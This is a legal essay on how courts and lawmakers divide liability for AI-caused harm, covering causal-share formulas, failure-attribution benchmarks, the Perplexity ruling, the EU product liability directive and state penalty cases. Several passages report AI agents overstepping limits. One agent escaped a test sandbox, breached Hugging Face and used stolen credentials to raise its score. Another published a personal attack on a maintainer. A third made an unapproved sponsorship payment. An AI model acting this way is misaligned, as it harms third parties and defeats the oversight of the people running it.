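Under several liability, a company that carelessly failed to guard against a deliberate attack might pay very little, because most jurors would blame the attacker far more. The Restatement (Third) therefore makes a defendant who failed to protect someone from the specific risk of an intentional wrong liable for the wrongdoer's share as well. Florida's highest court went further in *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), a case about a shooting in a Walmart car park, and held that juries should not divide fault between a careless business and a gunman.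 Florida's legislature changed that rule in 2023 for property owners, but Vandana Joshi could still cite the case against OpenAI if Florida law governs her claim.

A defendant can normally seek contribution only from someone who was also liable to the victim, so the developer could recover nothing from a platform that Section 230 protects. States differ on whether a jury may still assign a percentage of responsibility to an immune party. In states that allow this, if liability is several, meaning each defendant owes only its own share, the worker cannot recover the platform's share of the damages.

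Developers and deployers can also agree in advance which of them will bear a loss. Their agreement does not bind the worker, but it may matter more to the two companies than the jury's percentages do.

Juries assign those percentages without a formula. Under the Restatement (Third), they consider the nature of each party's conduct, including any awareness of the risk or intent to harm, and how strongly that conduct is connected to the injury. Researchers have tried to quantify the causal part of that judgement.

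### The degree of responsibility

In 2004 the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a measure based on the Halpern–Pearl definition of a cause. Let k be the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on this one cause alone. Then:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

If a candidate wins a vote 6–5, each of the six supporters could have changed the result alone, so k is 0 and each has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch sides before one person's vote decided the result, so k is 5 and each voter has a degree of 1/6.

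In the rumour example, three accounts each brought 60 people to a crowd of 200 that turns violent above 100. If one account drops out, the post from either of the other two becomes decisive, so each account has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. Nothing would replace the chatbot's post, so its degree is 1.

These degrees of responsibility are not meant to add up to 1. In the 6–5 election, each of the six winning voters has a degree of 1, for a total of 6. A court could therefore use the measure to rank causes, but not to divide $1 million in damages.

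Chockler and Halpern also distinguished responsibility from blame, which depends on what a person believed beforehand. They imagined a firing squad of ten marksmen in which one rifle holds a live bullet and nobody knows which. The marksman who fires the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. Similarly, the developer's chatbot might be fully responsible for this riot in Chockler and Halpern's sense, even though before the launch the developer would have expected any single conversation to contribute almost nothing to one.

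### Shapley shares

The Shapley value produces shares that add up to the total. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation. To apply it to an injury, an analyst adds the parties one at a time, records how much each raises the chance of injury, and averages each party's results over every possible order.

Suppose the chance of injury is 0.1 with the user alone, 0.3 with the user and the model, 0.3 with the user and the platform, and 0.9 with all three. It is 0 without the user, because nobody else would have asked for the post.

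| Order of arrival | User adds | Model adds | Platform adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| User, model, platform | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| User, platform, model | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Model, user, platform | 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Platform, user, model | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Model, platform, user | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Platform, model, user | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.433 | 0.233 | 0.233 |

Dividing each average by 0.9 gives the user about 48% and the model and the platform about 26% each. Removing one party at a time would work less well because the reductions add up to more than the total risk. The chance of injury falls by 0.9 without the user, 0.6 without the model and 0.6 without the platform. These reductions total 2.1, more than twice the 0.9 being divided.

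The precision is misleading because only the case with all three parties happened, and someone has to estimate the chance of harm in the others. The dispute over whether the user could have found help elsewhere becomes a dispute over one of these estimates, the chance of harm with only the user and the platform. Suppose the developer persuades the court that the user could have written almost as convincing a post without help, so that this chance was 0.7 instead of 0.3. The model's share then falls from 26% to 11%, and the platform's rises to 33%.

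The shares also depend on which parties are counted separately. If one company trained the model and another deployed it, and the post required both, each gets about 19%. Their combined share is 37%, although the chatbot did the same thing as before. A company could therefore reduce the AI side's share by doing both the training and the deployment itself.

Adding the attacker to the calculation shows that a causal share does not measure blame. If nobody gets hurt without him, he and the user each receive 31.5% because neither could have caused the injury without the other, yet few people would blame them equally. A Shapley calculation could help a jury compare causal contributions if someone had measured the probabilities, but the jury would still have to decide how careless each party was.

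### Grading responsibility by intent

Several proposals from 2026 try to combine cause and fault in a scheme designed for AI. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) starts from the deliberate choices people make at every stage of an AI system's life and sorts them into five layers: the goal that training optimises, the training itself, deployment, the user's request, and supervision afterwards. For each layer, a court would ask who made the choice, whether it foreseeably caused the harm, and what share of the responsibility whoever made it should bear.

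The more specifically someone intended an output, the more responsible they are for it. Hilbert compares a language model to a die with an enormous number of sides. The developer set the probability of each side but did not choose any particular roll, so it is responsible for careless design and for risks it should have known about. A user who asks for a particular fake news report has a much more specific intention.

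The layers help separate a developer's responsibility from a deployer's. Hilbert describes a chat service that fails to connect a prompt about a school shooting with later questions about one school's map and nearby gun shops. If the service's designer had removed the chatbot's memory between messages and added no safeguards, Hilbert would shift responsibility from the model's developer towards that designer. But a company further from the user can still be responsible. He notes that Google remained a defendant in the Setzer case because it had allegedly contributed the underlying technology while knowing the risks.

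The scheme is better at ranking the parties than at producing percentages. Hilbert acknowledges four gaps: the difficulty of proving each company's share in a long supply chain, the opacity of models, changes in behaviour after deployment and the slowness of lawsuits. For contributions that nobody can separate, he falls back on joint and several liability. The hostel worker's injury is of that kind, so the worker would be no better off than under the old rule. Intent is also less useful than it appears, because choosing a training goal is always intentional, just as building a hostel is. Whether the developer should pay depends mainly on what it should have foreseen, which is already the central question in negligence.

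### The responsibility tensor

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, offer a formula instead. They define a party's causal contribution as the difference between two probabilities:

contribution = P(harm, given what happened) − P(harm, with that party's decisions neutralised)

A party's responsibility is proportional to its contribution to the harm if it could reasonably have foreseen that harm, and zero otherwise. Institutions such as regulators and standards bodies bear the remaining responsibility. A three-way table, called a "tensor", records each party's responsibility for each harm under each kind of obligation, such as regulation or professional practice. A party's overall responsibility is the sum of its entries, weighted by importance.

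With the probabilities from the Shapley example, the contributions are 0.9 for the user and 0.6 each for the model and the platform. If all three could foresee the harm and institutions bore none of it, the user would bear 43% and the model and platform 29% each. If the platform could not have foreseen it, the user would bear 60% and the model 40%. But institutions could equally bear a third of the total, because the formula fixes only the ratio between the parties. Hu and colleagues define the institutions' share as whatever is left over, so something else has to determine its size.

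The formula also fails where the but-for test does. In the case where the resident published a second post at the same moment, the formula gives both posts a contribution of zero and assigns all the responsibility to institutions that may have had little to do with the harm.

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can observe causal contribution directly, and they leave the weights to whoever governs each field. They illustrate the method with an agent that carries out tasks on websites. A monitor checks the agent's steps for patterns that often precede failure, such as a badly aimed search (risk 0.51) or a detour to an outside search engine (risk 0.43). Hu and colleagues trace the bad search to the developer of an add-on, and the detour to the platform operator for not restricting where the agent could go. The monitor may be a useful alarm, but its figures only predict failure, whereas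 the formula requires knowing how likely failure would have been if the add-on's developer had acted differently.

### Classifying the step that did the harm

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) divides responsibility between users and developers according to how the user and the AI were working together when things went wrong. It covers three situations: the user controls each step and uses the AI purely as a tool, the user and the AI plan together, or the AI drifts away from anything the user asked for.

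To classify a harmful step, a court would check the log for four things:

1. whether the user had set an overall goal
2. whether a chain of recorded subgoals or actions connects that goal to the harmful step
3. whether the step fell within the agent's permissions
4. whether the agent took a high-risk step, such as one that was irreversible or affected other people, without asking for confirmation.

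One of Yao's cases concerns a man who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) while he slept. The sponsorship was a means to his goal, but he had not approved it. Yao compares him to someone who hires an independent contractor and is generally not liable for how the contractor does the job. The developer or deployer might be liable for letting the agent make such a commitment without a spending limit or confirmation.

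If no chain connects the user's goal to the harmful step, Yao compares the agent to an employee on a "frolic", a legal term for leaving one's duties to pursue something else. The user is then not liable, and the developer is strictly liable for a defective design.

An incident from February 2026 resembles the hostel post more closely. A software maintainer rejected code written by an autonomous agent, and the agent reportedly wrote and published a personal attack on him. Its operator had given it broad freedom to contribute code and to blog, and had not reviewed the post. Yao would classify the delegation, the writing and the publication separately. This makes sense because the operator clearly approved the delegation but may never have imagined the agent writing or publishing such a post.

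In Yao's analogies, a human contractor is liable for their own carelessness, and so is an employee on a frolic, meaning one who has left their duties for their own purposes. An AI agent cannot pay, so Yao moves the liability to the developer. That may be good policy, but it doesn't follow from the older rules. The test is also hard to apply to broad instructions. Kolt imagines a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. A chain of subgoals could connect that goal to almost any business practice, honest or not.

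The scheme relies heavily on logs. If they are missing or selective, Yao would let the court draw an inference against whoever controlled the logging. That gives companies a sensible incentive to keep full logs, but when someone runs a downloaded model at home, the user controls the logging.

### Finding the faulty agent

Suppose the user gives the job to a team of agents. One summarises the rumour and drops the word "unconfirmed", another writes the news report, and a third publishes it. If different companies supplied the agents, each company's share of responsibility may depend on which agent made the error.

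*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for this problem, Who&When, with 184 failures from 127 systems of cooperating agents. It defines a decisive error as one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success, and if there are several, it blames the earliest. Under that rule the summarising agent is at fault for the hostel post, even though the writing agent could have checked the claim and the publishing agent could have asked permission. This convention is reasonable for debugging software, but a court has no reason to hold the earliest contributor solely responsible.

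Language models found the right agent at best 53.5% of the time and the right step only 14.2% of the time. For the one carefully hand-built system in the benchmark, they found the right step less than 9% of the time at best. Three human experts also found the task hard, spending about 84 hours on the labels and feeling unsure of 15% to 30% of them before discussing the cases.

Later results are better but still weak. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a method that beat its rivals at finding the faulty step, but every method tested was much worse at finding that step than at finding the responsible agent. In one set-up, where a language model screened the log directly, accuracy was 53% for the agent and 19% for the step on the hand-built system, and 42% and 29% on the automatically generated ones. *A Mechanistic Study of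 Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) also describes models' performance as poor, and investigates whether they represent the right answer internally but fail to output it.

A larger benchmark, Who&When Pro, has labels with a firmer causal basis. Its creators took successful runs, inserted a single error into each, and kept only the runs that then failed, so they know that the error caused the failure. *ReCast* (2026) reports 12,326 failed runs with 18 types of error. However, real failures often have several causes, and even in this benchmark some runs have more than one acceptable answer, according to *DeFA* (2026).

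An accuracy of 53.5% would only just pass the civil standard of proof, and only if the log in dispute resembled those in the benchmark. The result would also identify an agent, not a careless company. An expert could do better by rerunning the system with one message changed. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that such a rerun is necessary because someone who only reads a finished transcript can't distinguish a cause from something that merely coincided with the failure.

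A rerun can also mislead. Researchers saved 24 states of a test environment in which software tools fail at random, then restored several copies of each. The copies of each state behaved identically to one another, but they departed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states omitted the program's position in its sequence of random numbers, and restoring that position made all 24 match the original run. An expert's reruns may therefore agree with each other without reproducing the original event. It is unknown how much this matters for real agents, because the test involved no language model and the final result of the task never changed.

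### Who "accesses" a computer

American judges have begun to decide who is acting when an AI agent does something. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet with an optional assistant that can shop for the user. The assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to click. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the assistant off its site, then sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking statute. In March 2026, a trial judge ordered Perplexity to stop.

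The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, overturned that order on 4 August. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, reasoned that the assistant is "a tool, not a person", and that the statute punishes a person who intentionally accesses a computer. On the facts so far, that person was the user. Perplexity's servers guided the assistant but never accessed Amazon's. The court also read the statute narrowly because it is mainly a criminal law, and worried that Amazon's reading could turn ordinary shoppers into accomplices. It left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

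Smith stressed that the decision does not cover tort claims or companies that control their agents more closely. McCarthy (2026) welcomes the result in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. In comments published with that article, Goldman warns that a provider that helps too much might cross an "undefined and currently invisible line" and become the legal actor itself. He also points out that Amazon might have other claims against users, even though the decision clears Perplexity.

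If an agent logged in to the user's account and published the hostel post, the same reasoning would suggest that the user had accessed the platform. That would settle little about who is responsible for the worker's injury, because the developer might have been careless in letting an agent publish accusations without checking them. Yao also cites a California law, AB 316, that bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from avoiding liability simply because the system acted autonomously.

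### Breaches during safety tests

In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing the agent's hacking ability with its safety filters switched off. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) reports that the agent found a previously unknown software flaw and escaped the test environment before the breach. Hilbert reports roughly 17,600 recovered actions over four and a half days and says the agent used stolen login details to raise its score on the test.

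Some people asked why nobody had charged OpenAI with hacking. Techdirt describes a general view that charges are unlikely, because the statute requires intentional access and no human decided to break in. Robert Morris was convicted over a 1988 program that spread out of control and disabled much of the early internet, but he had released it deliberately and it was designed to enter other people's computers. The *Perplexity* ruling does not clear OpenAI, because no outside customer directed the agent in this case. If the agent is only a tool, its user was OpenAI or someone who worked there, and the obstacle to prosecution is the intent requirement.

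A negligence claim would not require intent. Responsibility would be much easier to divide than in the hostel case, because OpenAI trained the model, set its task, switched off the filters and built the enclosure that failed. It was the developer, deployer and user, so the schemes for dividing responsibility among those roles would all assign it to OpenAI. OpenAI could still argue that Hugging Face was careless about its own security, or seek contribution from whoever made the flawed software. Hugging Face would also have to prove its losses.

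Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and disclosed that its models had breached three companies. According to Techdirt, the instructions in some of these tests described the model's environment as a simulation, but a configuration error had left the model connected to real systems. A human security tester whose employer had said the same thing would have a good excuse, but Anthropic could hardly use it, because it wrote the instructions and made the error.

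## Rules that presume causation or do without it

Nobody can divide responsibility for the worker's injury until someone proves what caused it. The worker may never be able to prove it, because the log may be gone and the people in the crowd may not remember which post they saw. Under the ordinary rules the worker then bears the whole loss, even if the chatbot's post did lead to the attack. Lawmakers can shift some of that risk of error onto companies by telling courts to presume causation, barring particular defences, penalising conduct without tracing each injury, or making companies report and reduce dangers. They can also pay victims from a common fund.

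### The EU's new product liability law

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) contains the European Union's new rules. They apply to products that companies put on the market or into service after 8 December 2026, one day earlier than in the original text. Liability is strict, and software, including cloud-based AI systems, now counts as a product. A chatbot released before the cut-off stays under the 1985 rules, at least until an update changes it substantially.

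The directive suits AI supply chains fairly well. If a deployer builds its chatbot on another company's defective model, the worker can claim the full loss from either company. A deployer that substantially modifies a model outside the developer's control, perhaps by fine-tuning it, counts as a manufacturer itself. The directive does not cover free, open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

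A harder question is whether a chatbot's words are part of the product. The recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council on liability* (2024) treat software as a product but exclude information, such as the content of an e-book. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of a reader hurt by following an Austrian newspaper column, which advised leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

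The developer would argue that the hostel post is information too. The worker would reply that the defect is in the software, which turns unchecked accusations into news reports. The recitals give the worker some support, because under them a manufacturer that designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour remains liable when that behaviour causes harm. The worker's argument is stronger than the newspaper reader's, since the chatbot composed the text in response to a request, but European courts have not yet settled the point.

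### Disclosure and presumptions

A claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. The directive makes the defect and the causal link easier to prove:

1. A claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order disclosure. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The defendant may have to compile new documents that explain its data.
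2. The court presumes a defect if the defendant withholds that evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use.
3. Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes the causal link if the damage is of a kind that typically follows from such a defect.
4. If proof is still excessively difficult after disclosure, the court presumes the defect, the causal link or both, provided the claimant shows that what the court is to presume is likely.

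The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

Disclosure might help the hostel worker more than the presumptions do. It could give the worker the developer's safety tests and its instructions to the chatbot. If the developer refused, the court would presume the defect. But the worker would first need some reason to think that this developer's chatbot wrote the post.

The presumption about typical damage works best for familiar accidents, such as a faulty charger that starts a fire. According to the recitals, courts should judge what is typical mainly from similar cases, and very few cases involve chatbots, rumours and crowds.

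The last presumption lowers the standard of proof. German judges, for instance, normally have to be convinced that a fact is true, so letting a claimant show only that it is likely makes a big difference. The European Parliament and Council give having to explain an AI system's inner workings as an example of excessive difficulty. The claimant doesn't have to explain why the system is hard to understand.

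That would help with the link between the developer's design and the chatbot's words. The later links are difficult to prove for more ordinary reasons, such as deleted messages and unreliable memories. The directive mentions technical and scientific complexity "in particular", so other difficulties could also count, but a court might not accept these.

Even a court that generously put each of the five links at 0.8 could find the chain too weak. Presuming the link from design to words would raise the probability of the whole chain only from 0.33 to 0.41. If "likely" means more than one half, the court would have to presume a second link as well for the worker to win. A person assaulted in a town exposed to slanted posts would have a weaker claim, with only a 23% chance of being one of the excess cases.

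### What the developer can still argue

The developer could rebut the presumption of a causal link by replaying the conversation without the alleged defect and getting the same post, or by showing that the crowd would have formed anyway. It has a separate defence if nobody could have discovered the defect at the time. The test is the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, not what the company knew. The test applies for as long as the manufacturer controls the product, so a developer that can still update its chatbot can't rely only on what was known at launch.

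Under Article 13, a manufacturer owes the full amount even when damage results from both a defect and somebody else's act, so a developer could not reduce its liability by blaming the attacker. The recitals give the example of a hacker who exploits a security flaw. A man who attacks a stranger after a rumour spreads is further removed from the product, and a national court might still decide that the defect did not legally cause the injury. But the court would find it harder to reach the result in *Patterson v. Meta*, where the killer's decision ended the platforms' responsibility.

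Under the directive, the victim's own fault can reduce or end the manufacturer's liability. A developer sued over a user's suicide could argue that the user was at fault, and national courts would have to decide whether a person in crisis can be at fault in this sense. The directive might therefore favour injured people who were not users, whereas in the American platform cases plaintiffs did best when the injured person was the user.

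If a presumption is false and the manufacturer can't disprove it, the manufacturer pays for harm it didn't cause. DIHK, the umbrella body for Germany's chambers of industry and commerce, objected that the burden-of-proof rules in the German bill went beyond what the directive required and would create disproportionate bureaucracy. Ramakrishnan fears that strict liability would lead developers to withhold useful features, and presumptions might have the same effect.

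The European Parliament and Council reply that manufacturers understand their products far better than injured people do. They also deny that the rules reverse the burden of proof, because the claimant must still show that the defect or the causal link is likely. Their first point is a good answer for facts about the model, but it is much weaker for facts about the crowd, which the developer knows no better than the worker does.

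### Harms the directive leaves out

Only individuals can recover compensation, and only for death, injury, damage to property or the loss of data. Injury includes psychological harm that a doctor would recognise. Discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely financial losses do not qualify by themselves, although a victim may have a claim under another law.

The worker's injury clearly qualifies. A company that owned the hostel could not claim for broken windows, and a resident who was frightened for months would need a medically recognised condition to claim. A gradual rise in hostility towards migrants is not on the directive's list of damage, so the directive provides no compensation for the diffuse harm of the slanted posts unless it leads to an injury that someone can trace.

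### Late national laws

Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. With less than four months left, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to the law firm Reed Smith's survey, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve more had draft laws, seven had taken early steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

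Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October, and the government published it on 27 October. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* that, as of 4 December, Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament, although public consultation on its draft had ended three weeks earlier.

The delay matters because a directive binds governments and generally gives private parties no rights against each other. A worker in a country that has not passed a new law would have to ask judges to interpret the old law as consistently with the directive as possible, or sue the state for being late.

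Countries are also adopting different versions of the directive. Reed Smith reports that the Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding language than "excessive difficulties", and doubts whether the directive allows this. The directive does allow countries to deny manufacturers a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered, and Finland does so. A developer could therefore face more liability for the same chatbot in Finland than in Germany.

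### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a second law in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. A court would have presumed that a defendant's fault caused an AI system's output, or its failure to produce one, if the claimant showed that the defendant had broken a duty meant to prevent the damage, that the breach had probably influenced the output, and that the output had led to the damage.

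In the rumour example, that would have covered the link between the developer's conduct and the post. The worker would still have had to prove everything that happened after the chatbot wrote it.

The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 in a drive to simplify EU law. Members of the European Parliament argued in October 2026 over whether to revive it (Stanciuc 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a new law that also covered AI testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, replied that the EU already had a full rulebook in the AI Act.

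Kokalari's answer is incomplete, because the AI Act lets regulators fine companies but gives injured people no right to damages. The product liability directive fills part of that gap. It doesn't reach a user who publishes a false accusation, or a company whose defective system causes only financial loss. Brando Benifei, an Italian socialist, raised the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the AI supply chain in an interview for Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*

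### Blaming the AI in California

California has made a much smaller change. AB 316, now Civil Code section 1714.46, only bars the defence that an AI system "autonomously caused the harm". If an agent had decided by itself to publish the hostel post, its developer could not avoid liability by blaming the agent.

Defendants had rarely argued that an AI caused the harm autonomously. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, found no example of the defence succeeding. Its main illustration is a Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity". A tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay him about $812.

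Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, objected that the bill might stop defendants from presenting any evidence about how an AI system had behaved. Legislators amended it in September 2025. The final version expressly lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault.

That amendment leaves the developer of the hostel chatbot with nearly all of its arguments. The developer can't claim that the agent acted alone, but it can claim that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do, and the two claims often describe the same events. The worker must still prove every link in the causal chain and bears the loss if one can't be proved.

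The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025) relays a warning that removing a defence might encourage more lawsuits, and that each day in court costs about $10,500 in staff time. Any increase is likely to be small because the defence had never worked. The law is more useful as a precaution in case a judge one day accepts the defence.

### Penalties in *New Mexico v. Meta*

A state can often avoid having to prove individual causation by suing over a company's conduct. New Mexico's attorney general sued Meta in 2023 under the state's consumer-protection law. In March 2026 a jury found that the company had made false or misleading statements about children's safety and engaged in unconscionable trade practices, DW reported.

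The jury imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 on each of two counts for 37,500 users, according to KANW's *Santa Fe jury awards New Mexico $375M in Meta child exploitation case* (2026):

37,500 × 2 × $5,000 = $375 million

New Mexico had asked for penalties based on all 207,800 of its monthly teenage users, which would have totaled more than $2 billion. The jury didn't explain in court why it chose 37,500, about a quarter of the state's teenagers. The penalty therefore depended mainly on how many people the jury counted and very little on how badly anyone was hurt.

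Causation mattered again in the second stage, when Judge Bryan Biedscheid decided whether Meta was a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right the public shares. In August he found that Meta's platforms were a "significant contributing factor" in the mental health crisis among the state's young people, in an order quoted by The Piñon Post's *NM judge slaps Meta with $567M child safety fund* (2026). He ordered the company to pay $567 million, including $420 million for treatment.

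This required a finding about young people as a group, much like general causation in the slanted-posts example. The money pays for services, so the state doesn't have to work out whose illness Meta caused. Biedscheid declined to make Meta change its algorithms because of concerns about Section 230 and the First Amendment. Meta said it would appeal.

Penalties have two drawbacks as a response to diffuse harm. They go to the state, so a family that could prove its child's injury gets nothing from them directly. They may also be too small to change a large company's behaviour. The Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026) puts Meta's 2025 profit at about $60 billion. The two New Mexico sums total $942 million, which is less than six days of profit at that rate.

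A second New Mexico case shows the opposite problem. A jury found that Meta had committed 43,899,720 violations by misleading Facebook users about privacy, misinformation, hate speech and other matters. At $5,000 each, the maximum penalty was $219 billion, more than the company's 2025 revenue. In October Judge Francis Mathew reduced it to $25 billion, or about $570 per violation (Hendricks, 2026, *'No corporation is too powerful'*). When the law lets a state count each user or each view separately, the total can be almost any size, and the penalty depends more on what the judge considers proportionate than on the formula.

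### *Florida v. OpenAI* and the free-speech objection

Florida's suit against OpenAI applies this approach to a chatbot. Vandana Joshi has to prove that ChatGPT contributed to her husband's death at Florida State University, but a state seeking penalties for a company's conduct does not have to trace each injury to that conduct. Florida's deceptive-practices statute allows up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. As in New Mexico, the total could depend on whether each misleading statement, each person who relied on one, or each conversation counts as a violation.

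Tone's warning that liability would make developers block lawful answers also applies to large penalties. The concern is weakest when the state punishes false claims about the product, because the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading advertising and a developer can avoid the penalty by describing its safeguards accurately. The concern is much stronger when the state penalizes the answers themselves. A penalty for every slanted post about migrants would make a government agency the judge of political speech, even if the posts did increase assaults.

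### Reporting indirect harm

Some laws require companies to report harm to a regulator instead of paying for it. A reporting rule can use a loose causal standard because a mistaken report does far less damage than a mistaken judgment.

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as one that "directly or indirectly leads to" death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of rules that protect fundamental rights. In draft guidance from 2025, the European Commission gave the example of a system that misreads a medical scan, leading a doctor to make the wrong diagnosis and the patient to suffer harm. An incident can therefore be reportable even if a human decision came between the output and the harm.

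The provider of a high-risk system must report an incident once it has established a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one, normally within 15 days of learning of the incident. The hostel chatbot probably isn't high-risk, but developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents. If the worker's injuries were severe, one of these developers might have to report the attack long before any court could decide what caused it.

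American states have set much higher thresholds. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

| Law | Causal wording | Harm covered |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | "Directly or indirectly leads to" | One death or serious harm to one person's health can be enough |
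| SB 53, catastrophic risk | "Materially contribute to" | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage |
| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | "Caused or materially enabled" | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage |

SB 53 also requires reports of some smaller incidents, such as a developer losing control of a model that then injures someone. But it excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, so the "available elsewhere" defence is part of the definition. It also excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute.

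Under the June 2025 version of the RAISE Act, harm inflicted by a human intermediary counted as the developer's only if three conditions held: the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the human's conduct was a foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and better design or security could reasonably have prevented the harm. A court would ask similar questions in a negligence case. They make sense for deciding who pays, but they are a poor test for whether an urgent report is required, because a company could spend months arguing about them.

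If a company fails to report a danger, the regulator may not learn of it until more people have been hurt, but if the company reports too much, officials may miss the serious cases among the trivial ones. Reports can also become evidence, which gives companies a reason to interpret "indirectly" narrowly. Legislators can reduce that incentive by keeping reports confidential and providing that a report is not an admission of fault. California exempts incident reports from its public-records law, although a plaintiff may still obtain the underlying facts in a lawsuit.

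### Duties to reduce systemic risk

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess risks that stem from their design, their algorithms or the way people use them. These risks include illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, public security, elections, minors and people's mental health. The companies must take reasonable and proportionate steps to reduce those risks and pay for an independent audit every year.

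The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking these rules. Fortune (2026) puts Meta's 2025 revenue at $201 billion, so its maximum fine would be about $12 billion. The Commission would not have to show that anyone was injured. It could ask whether the platform in the rumour example had studied how its recommendations spread accusations against named places, and what it did with the results.

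The Act also gives approved researchers access to platform data, which could supply some of what the slanted-posts study needs, such as how many people in each town saw each post. The data alone would not show how many assaults followed.

Critics fear that vague duties encourage censorship. In 2025 the Republican majority on the US House Judiciary Committee called the Act a "foreign censorship threat". A platform that is unsure what counts as a risk to civic discourse may well remove lawful posts to be safe, which harms the people who wrote them. Supporters answer that companies must consider freedom of expression when choosing their measures, and that many measures don't remove anything. For example, the platform could slow the spread of an unverified accusation, or ask users to read it before sharing. But slowing the spread of lawful speech is still a restriction, and whether it is proportionate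 depends on evidence that it prevents harm.

### Paying victims from a fund

The US Congress created a no-fault compensation system for vaccine injuries in 1986, when lawsuits were driving manufacturers out of the market. A vaccine tax pays for it, at 75 cents per dose for each disease prevented. A table lists injuries and the period after vaccination in which each must begin. If a person has a severe allergic reaction within four hours of a tetanus vaccine, for instance, the programme presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government proves another cause. People with unlisted injuries must prove that the vaccine caused them.

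About 60% of awards come from settlements in which the government has not concluded that the vaccine caused the injury. Some of the money must therefore go to people whose illness had another cause, and everyone who buys a vaccine shares the cost of that error.

A similar fund for chatbots could be cheap. The $23.1 million needed for the 231 excess assaults in the slanted-posts example comes to $2.31 a year for each of 10 million users. Deciding whom to pay would be difficult. The vaccine table depends on a known dose and on medical evidence that links it to a particular injury within a particular time. There is no comparable evidence linking a particular assault to a post. If the fund paid all 1,000 victims in full, it would cost more than four times as much, and most of the money would be for assaults that would have happened anyway.

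A table would be easier to draw up for users whom a chatbot harmed directly. It might cover a suicide within a week of a conversation in which the chatbot supplied the method. Even then, researchers would have to show that such conversations raise the risk, because people already planning suicide may be more likely to have them.

The usual objection to a flat fee is that it makes careful developers pay for careless ones. Insurers handle a similar problem by charging more to customers with worse records, and a fund could do the same if someone could measure each developer's record. It could also recover its payments from a developer that had been at fault. The vaccine programme largely removed the financial pressure on manufacturers to be careful, because claimants must go to the fund first and the Supreme Court held in 2011 that they cannot sue manufacturers over a vaccine's design.

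The EU directive more narrowly allows member states to use or create funds for victims of defective products when nobody is liable under the directive or the liable company is insolvent. These funds should preferably not use public money. Such a fund would help victims if a small developer went bankrupt after a large claim, but they would still need to prove that a defective product caused their damage.

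### American bills on AI liability

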